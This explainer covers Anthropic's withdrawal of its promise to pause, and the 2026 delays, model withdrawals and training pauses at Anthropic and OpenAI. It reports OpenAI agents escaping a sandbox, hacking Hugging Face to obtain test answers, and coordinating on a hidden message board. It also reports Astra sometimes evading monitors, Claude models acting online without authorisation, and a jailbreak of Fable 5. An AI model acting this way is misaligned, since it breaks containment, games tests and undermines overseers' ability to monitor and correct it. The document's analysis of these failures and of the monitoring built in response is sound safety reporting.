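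Finally, Karnofsky thought that goals work best when they are difficult but achievable. ASL-3 had motivated people across the company, but ASL-4 was so daunting that staff could only try ideas that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope for more time. He did not rule out pausing alone in the future, and has a private document on when it might make sense. He objected to promising it in advance, when no one could know what the evidence or the politics would be.

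### What the company said

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change, and they overlap with Karnofsky's:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
- The US government had turned towards competition and economic growth, and safety had gained little ground at the federal level.
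- One company might find the protections for later thresholds very hard, or impossible, to provide alone.

Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made them easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It would have been worse than withdrawing the promise, because Anthropic could have kept the word "pause" in its policy while making sure it never had to pause.

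In the policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose influence and the ability to do safety research. Karnofsky partly disagrees. He believes some competitors would welcome a rival's pause, so he doesn't think the race is mainly a coordination problem. If he is right, a promise to stop when everyone else does will not get those companies to join a pause, and only governments can.

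Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that a unilateral promise to stop made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn. That is fair with regard to its existing protections, which Anthropic did not lower. But it had promised to stop under certain conditions, and it withdrew that promise before those conditions arose.

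### Would the old policy have allowed this anyway?

Under its old policy, Anthropic could already lower its own requirements if a careless competitor had reached a threshold, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world.

The table compares the two policies when Anthropic has a model that crosses a high threshold and its security isn't ready.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 and later |
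|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Find an equally good interim measure or delete the weights; pause pretraining of equally capable models | Delay, but only for a model that can automate AI research and only while the lead lasts |
| A competitor is some months behind | Same as above | Probably no duty to delay |
| A careless competitor has crossed the threshold or is about to | May lower its requirements if the danger is serious, but must say so publicly | No duty to delay; must explain its reasoning in a Risk Report |
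| Every competitor is well protected | Must still meet its own standard | For a model that can automate AI research, delay until it matches them |

The exception would have led to much the same result only if a careless competitor was already at the threshold or very close to it. Otherwise, the old promise was stronger. The biggest difference is in the second row, since the old policy did not let Anthropic go ahead just because a competitor might catch up later in the year.

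Anthropic might have struggled to use the exception even with a careless competitor. It would have had to say that the competitor posed a serious risk to the world, which is hard to prove in Karnofsky's grey zone. The same uncertainty made the case for a pause unconvincing.

In February, Anthropic relied on its power to amend the policy and didn't claim that the exception applied. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky had considered keeping the old rule until Anthropic needed the exception, but decided against it because staff would have had two conflicting plans, and because he thought that abandoning the promise at the last moment would send a worse message to other developers.

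As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could weaken them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

### What the critics said

Oliver Habryka, who had already challenged Anthropic's claims about ASL-3, thought Anthropic could never have kept its promise to resist state-backed hackers. He says Anthropic employees repeatedly told him that the company was aiming for this and would pause if it failed. When he doubted them, they told him to defer to the company's security experts. Habryka had warned people to expect Anthropic to change the ASL-4 standard before having to meet it.

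Habryka thinks the false confidence affected other people's strategies as well as Anthropic's reputation. When people told him that the United States had to build powerful AI before China, he replied that China would steal the weights. They answered that Anthropic had promised to prevent this, so preventing it must be possible. He believes some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how unlikely Anthropic was to succeed.

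Outsiders can't check those private conversations, but one exchange was public. In 2023, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. After the change, Hubinger said he had been describing what the text said and had not claimed that it would never change. The text was clear, but the critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and those doubts were justified.

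The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thought that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, although he was glad it had said so early. He argued that public anger gave the old rule its force, because staff knew that breaking it would be embarrassing and worked to avoid having to. Without a rule to break, he wrote, outsiders have only "statements of intent" and must decide whether they trust Anthropic's leaders. He expected public goals to help, but to offer weak protection once the company had a strong reason to ignore them.

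Some Anthropic staff accepted part of this criticism. Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, an employee who prefers the new policy but said the early text and many employees' statements had made the promises sound much firmer than they were. Thomas called this poor judgement, including on his own part. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. Even Habryka says Karnofsky himself had been consistent about it.

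Chris Painter of METR worried about losing a fixed stopping point. He told TIME that danger might now rise gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm. This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's approach, because Risk Reports can describe each small increase accurately without anyone ever having to decide that the total is too high.

Williams and Freund viewed the change rather negatively at first, then more positively. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to launch a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred an honest policy to one the company would abandon or explain away when it came time to pause, and they valued the new reporting on internal models.

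They also thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it launches models above a certain level of ability. Neither promise would have required it to stop while others continued, so Karnofsky's main argument doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't make them. They said that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it.

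### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic kept discussing pauses after February. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported in June that the company wanted developers to be able to slow down or stop if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. Anthropic still warned that stopping alone could backfire. In October, it gave itself until 15 January 2027 to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

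The Roadmap has produced some results without the threat of a pause. Anthropic launched its security research projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it also met a goal on finding ways around its own weapons safeguards nearly three months early. These results are encouraging for Karnofsky's view of achievable goals. But starting a security project is far easier than stopping a state from stealing model weights, and no published result yet shows how much closer Anthropic is to preventing such a theft.

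Anthropic has also paused some of its work when no rule required it. It stopped part of its training in the summer, mainly over containment. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this second pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

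Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, instead wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

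Karnofsky had expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look over-alarmist and probably help its rivals raise money. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The rise is weak evidence against his prediction, because delaying a launch costs much less than halting training for years, and the politics of AI had changed since February. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at a real cost to itself. The new pause was only days old in early December, so it did not yet meet his condition.

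## What was held back between April and July 2026, and on whose decision?

In April 2026, Anthropic halted most new product features and moved staff, including researchers, to security work. This is the closest known case of a developer holding work back to protect a model's weights. Anthropic made the decision itself and has not said whether it delayed any training run. The more visible restrictions of those months had other causes. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of what users might do with it. The US government then made Anthropic withdraw two newer models from 12 June to 1 July, and asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 to a small group first.

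### Anthropic's security effort in April

In early April, Anthropic's security team set a company-wide goal of strengthening defences, ahead of other work, including research, where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough "to be a target for well-resourced attackers", and staff were running autonomous AI agents on a scale that older access controls and monitoring could not handle. Anthropic was also adding infrastructure so quickly that its security had to grow too.

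An attacker who targets Mythos may well want its weights, so this effort was at least partly about securing them. The concern about agents is closer to a containment concern.

Anthropic did not say who the well-resourced attackers were. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, still excluded state attackers and sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security covers, and said that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". If Anthropic meant states, its own standard did not protect the model from the most likely thieves. If it meant wealthy criminal groups, the standard already covered them, and the April effort was meant to meet that standard more reliably.

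Anthropic had also already opened an early version of the model to its staff on 24 February, about six weeks before the effort began. In its 2023 policy, the company had planned to have the security ready before training a model that needed it.

Anthropic lists these results:

- It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.
- It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.
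- It made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating.
- It retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services.
- It tightened the isolated environments in which it runs its workloads.
- It expanded monitoring on its machines, so that staff can see unexpected behaviour as it happens.

The default block goes further than Anthropic's earlier speed limits on outgoing data, which a thief could get around by sending data slowly. To get past the block, a thief has to find an already approved connection or change the rules. The block would also hinder a model trying to reach the internet from inside a cluster.

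Cutting standing access matters because Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not commit the company to stopping people who have it. Cutting it also leaves attackers fewer accounts worth hijacking. The identity checks make it harder for someone who has taken over one internal service to move to another.

Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated out of pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. Product teams stopped developing most new features and "surfaces", the places where people use Anthropic's models.

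Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The halt therefore depended on the state of the work rather than a date, as a delay for security should. But Anthropic has not published the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were or how many concerned the weights.

### Was any training late?

Anthropic has not said whether any training run started late, slowed down or stopped because of the April effort. The effort probably delayed some research, since the company says that security took priority over research and that researchers left pretraining and RL. No public evidence shows that a run stopped. A run can continue while some of the researchers do other work, so the move may have delayed later runs more than the current one.

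Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, about two months after the security work began, so there was no long halt to all launches. Without that work, however, the two models might have come out in May.

Even if Anthropic published the dates, they would be hard to interpret, because in April it also froze changes to its RL environments for about a month to fix faulty training tasks. A late run that spring could have been delayed by the freeze rather than by security concerns.

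By August, Anthropic was "not slowing development broadly", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Most teams had returned to their usual work by then, so this is weak evidence of the company's position in April.

The main account of the effort is Anthropic's own, published after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, so the company had an obvious reason to show that it had taken security seriously beforehand. The details are specific enough to be credible, and Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

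Earlier in August, before that account came out, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. That may still be right, because Anthropic didn't tie its April effort to slowing a particular model, but by then Anthropic had spent months putting security ahead of other work.

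### Who got Claude Mythos Preview, and why

Anthropic first held Mythos Preview back from widespread use by its own staff. According to the model's system card, this was the first time Anthropic had arranged a 24-hour alignment review before allowing such use. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. The review went well, and staff got access on 24 February.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

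The stated reason was the risk of misuse. In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders can use that ability to find and fix flaws, but attackers can use it too, so Anthropic chose to give defenders a head start.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, by the blogger Simon Willison, quotes Anthropic as saying it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it could give wider access to models of this class. Anthropic planned to try these safeguards on a less capable Opus model. It launched Fable 5 with such safeguards in June. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

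Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did not require any of this. A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from" the RSP, which had no cyber threshold that Mythos Preview could have crossed.

Weight security is not among the stated reasons for the restricted release. Anthropic judged its protections, including those against weight theft, to be at least as strong as its earlier ASL-3 measures. The small release may have helped slightly by reducing the customer traffic that could hide a theft. But partners could use the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own, and a company mainly worried about theft would have had good reason to keep the weights in fewer places.

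### Unauthorised users got in anyway

According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity.

Fortune (2026), again citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that supplier.

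The group could send requests to the model, but there are no reports that it copied the weights, and Anthropic could still cut off its access. The incident shows how much a restricted release depends on suppliers. More than 50 organisations had legitimate access, and a contractor with the right login and a good guess was enough to let others in.

### Why Anthropic withdrew two models in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, the company received an order from the US Commerce Department.

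The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer to make sure it complied. It later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

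The government gave several explanations for the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence and, according to Gizmodo, did not mention cybersecurity. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote when the controls ended that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

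Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

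If those tests are right, the Amazon report was poor evidence that Fable 5 posed a new danger. The government may have had other evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). He named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the fix. Kessler also said that no other department had to approve the order.

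### The legal basis for the order

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect without public rulemaking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm, the letter relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
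- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia.

The main legal question was whether using a model counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. But a customer who sends a prompt to Fable never receives the weights. Commerce had also said in three opinions from 2009 to 2014 that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export.

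The government could answer that foreign companies can learn a great deal from a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies, a method called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this unconvincing. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code.

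The order was probably easiest to justify for foreign employees who work directly with the weights. But they had nothing to do with the jailbreak, and Rozenshtein warned that excluding them could remove some of the people needed to fix it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order overturned.

The government began easing the controls three days later, on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations and to the company's foreign staff. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of nearly 19 days. Some Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5.

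### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI but did not order it to release its next model first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

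Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the default.

No published legal order backed the request. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a voluntary system for testing models before release, but they had not finished it. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but calling the request voluntary understates the pressure on the company. Commerce had taken a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier, and Kessler later said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

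OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution, and might have staggered the release to some extent without the government's involvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack without help. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the Critical cyber threshold, so the rule to halt development did not apply. But it said that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

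CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration then lifted the restriction. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The request probably delayed the broad launch by less than 13 days, since OpenAI might have begun with a preview anyway.

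### Which of these were delays for security?

| What stopped or waited | For how long | Who decided | Stated reason | A delay for weight security or containment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new Anthropic features; some pretraining and RL researchers' usual work | Early April to early summer for most teams | Anthropic | Attackers, internal agents and fast-growing infrastructure | Yes, for product work and some research; unknown for training runs |
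| Wide internal use of Mythos Preview | 24 hours in February | Anthropic | Possible damage to internal systems | Yes, briefly, for containment |
| General release of Mythos Preview | No release planned; Fable 5 followed in June | Anthropic | Misuse of its cyber abilities | No |
| Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July; some Mythos 5 users got it back on 26 June, others later | Commerce Department | Military-intelligence use in the letter; a jailbreak in officials' accounts | No |
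| Broad release of GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Cyber abilities and time for testing | No |

The 24-hour review is a borderline case because Anthropic was checking how the model behaved, not repairing a sandbox. But it did delay internal use until it had some assurance that the model would not harm its systems.

In the two government cases, officials used "security concerns" to mean national security and, in practice, whether users could get dangerous help from the models. As far as the public record shows, neither company had to improve the protection of its weights before the restrictions ended. The June order came after the launch, so it was a withdrawal rather than a delay.

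No company attributed any of these decisions to a stop rule in its own safety framework. Anthropic said no such rule led to its decision on Mythos Preview, and OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below the level at which it must halt development. In the April effort, Anthropic put security ahead of product work and research less than two months after withdrawing its promise to pause.

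## What training was paused in the summer of 2026, and for how long?

After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest RL run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks around the same time. Neither company stopped all training, and both acted mainly because their models had accessed computers they were not supposed to. OpenAI also required stronger protection of its model weights before resuming work on its next model, Astra, but it hasn't said whether this requirement alone delayed any run.

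### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it launched broadly that month, and the other was a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse harmful cyber requests and ran them without the classifiers that protect its products, so that it could find the upper limit of what they could do (OpenAI, 2026).

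The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They also used publicly exposed login details to get into four accounts on other services. OpenAI thinks the models were fixated on a narrow goal. It hasn't reported that any of its weights left the company, so this was a containment failure rather than a theft of weights.

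OpenAI's monitoring also failed. The company learned of the hack a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). On 5 August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had been working together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that no employee knew about. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who called close tracking of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest, mainly frontier RL runs and its staff's use of frontier models.

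### OpenAI's pauses in order

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July, straight after the incident | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet |
| Probably late July to early August | Paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for launch |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and paused Astra work that fell short of stricter controls |
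| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, and said its largest planned RL run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Launched the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The first halt was the most sudden. Many RL tasks involve running code, so the ban would also have stopped much of the RL training in those clusters. OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then decided workload by workload what could resume.

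OpenAI has not given exact dates for the two-week RL pause, but its wording suggests that the pause began soon after the break-in. If so, the pause was over, or nearly over, when OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. It would then have been a response to the escape and had little to do with the rule about Critical models. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, had testers attack them, and extended its monitoring to more of its work.

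The large run was delayed longer. It was on hold by 18 August and restarted ten days later. If OpenAI had held it back since the middle of July, the total delay was about six weeks. It is also unclear whether the run had begun before it was put on hold. In August, OpenAI called it the largest "planned" run, which suggests a postponement, but in September it said it had "restarted" a run it had paused.

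OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the larger runs OpenAI held back were for future versions of Astra. The longest pause therefore delayed GPT-6 Astra's successors more than the model itself, so OpenAI could launch it six days after restarting the run. The shorter pause did interrupt some of Astra's own training.

Two days before the launch, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It gave no date for resuming them.

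OpenAI made these decisions itself. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release. For the GPT-5.6 launch in June, by contrast, the government had asked for the delay.

### What kept running

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, and work on its products. Some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements and could continue too. OpenAI did not announce any pause in pretraining.

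OpenAI also did not announce that it was withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had taken part in the break-in. The version available to customers had safeguards that OpenAI had turned off for the hacking test. OpenAI later tested those safeguards against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. It did take the research prototype out of use, encrypting it and restricting researchers' access.

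On 18 August, OpenAI still had a "significant number" of Astra workloads to move to more secure environments. It moved its safety and alignment work first. That order makes sense, since a company that stops all work on a dangerous model also stops learning how the model behaves. But it may have delayed some of the paused research longer than the security work alone required.

### What OpenAI required before work resumed

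Most of the new requirements were about containment. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model, and for software that a model could compromise through its output, such as a program that scores the model's answers. In July, the models had escaped through a service outside their immediate test environment, so a stronger sandbox around the test alone would not have been enough.

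OpenAI also separated riskier work from the internet and from its other internal networks. It designed these barriers so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to get past them. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut accounts' permanent permissions, and began using its own models to attack the barriers continuously.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it was pausing Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter controls, which included "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" to guard against theft. Those activities had to wait until they complied. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, and tightened access to them.

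This is the closest known link between a training pause and weight security. A team with unencrypted copies of Astra might have had to stop until it fixed the problem, even if its sandbox was sound. OpenAI hasn't said whether this happened to any team, or which attackers the encryption is meant to stop. Encryption protects a stored copy if someone steals the disk, but the weights generally have to be readable while the model is running, so an attacker who controls the right server may still be able to copy them.

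#### Monitoring and its cost

OpenAI's new monitoring has several stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When a detector finds something worrying, it passes the case to larger automated investigators, which look at the model's reasoning, tool use and all its other actions in that session. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards.

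OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For a likely breach of an important security boundary, it contacts the safety, security and research teams at once. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. A model could therefore have up to an hour to act after the system first finds a problem. That is much shorter than the week OpenAI took to learn of the Hugging Face hack, but software can still do a lot in an hour.

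OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all RL training and testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the company extended the requirement to every use of the model with tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, which is the running of a model to produce output. If the model's attempts at RL tasks took 1,000 chips, checking them would take about 200 more. The run's other chips, which update the weights, would not add to this, so the compute for the whole run would rise by less than 20%. OpenAI said the figure varied a lot between workloads. It will not charge customers for the extra compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

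The monitors depend partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. This weakens them because Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI says its evidence on this comes largely from tests with such instructions.

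#### Evidence that the model would behave

OpenAI also wanted better evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend and stays within its limits. It now requires each Astra model to pass tests before staff may use it, and then gives access to a restricted group first.

One of OpenAI's tests, based on the July incident, gave models the hardest tasks from the same hacking benchmark and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its system card to warn that an absence of failures does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

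### How strong was the evidence that Astra was Critical?

One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. By 1 September, after more tests, it believed Astra had reached it.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have been trained on some of the answers, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate exercise led by experts, Astra took over a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

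Tests by Irregular, the outside security firm, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra also found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because the testers used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". Outsiders can't compare the targets, because OpenAI has kept their names and settings secret to protect systems that may still have the flaws. The public evidence shows that Astra could defeat some well-protected systems without help. Whether it could defeat "many" is a matter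 of judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious answer.

Because of the rating, OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and trained the model to refuse more dangerous requests. In a test of attempts to bypass its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Work on these misuse safeguards was part of the reason the launch was late.

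### Did OpenAI follow its rule for Critical models?

OpenAI's rule is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. Whether this pause satisfied the rule depends on when the rule began to apply and what counts as specifying the safeguards and controls.

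OpenAI has not published a document setting out a Critical standard. It did publish a list of controls on 7 August, a longer description on 18 August, and a public summary of its internal safeguards report with the system card on 3 September. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. No finished version is publicly known, and in November the company was still using the old ratings. It rated the next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

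On the reading that favours OpenAI, the company complied. The rule requires it to specify controls, and it did so on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical. It did not rate the model Critical until 1 September, when it already had the controls it thought necessary. Only work that met the stricter requirements continued in August, so no one was developing a possibly Critical model without the matching protection, which is presumably what the rule is meant to prevent. Before the launch, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards and OpenAI's leaders judged them sufficient, as the framework requires.

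**On the stricter reading,** OpenAI did not follow the framework's rule to "halt further development". The rule has no exception for work that seems safe enough, and OpenAI continued some Astra training while it was still settling the requirements. On 18 August, it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" them over the weeks since the July incident. OpenAI had also treated earlier models as High in biology and cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. If it had been equally cautious about the halt, the rule would have applied from 7 August. The framework also calls for extra protection during the development of any model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, not just models proved to be Critical.

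Journalists have also described the duty differently. Forlini wrote that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold. Axios wrote that OpenAI had to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, which is closer to what OpenAI did.

The favourable reading is convincing from 1 September. It is weaker for the three and a half weeks before that, because it treats a doubt about Critical as less serious than a doubt about High. Critical is the higher threshold, so a company has more reason to be cautious about it. If the rule applied in August, OpenAI should have stopped all Astra development until it had settled the new standard, but it stopped only part of it.

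The practical difference may have been small if OpenAI sorted the workloads correctly. Outsiders have to trust that it did, because OpenAI hasn't said how many workloads continued, who checked them, or what standard they had to meet.

OpenAI could have avoided much of this argument by updating the framework before any model became Critical, as it had said it expected to do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in April 2025 that the company had not worked out how to respond to such a model. OpenAI instead settled its requirements in a few weeks, after a serious incident and when the model already existed.

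No regulator is known to have accused OpenAI of breaking the Critical rule. California sued the company in November, but the state's attorney general said the case concerned at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from test environments. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to put safeguards in place.

### What Anthropic paused

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar cases and, on 30 July, reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests run by an outside company. Someone had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of anything. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

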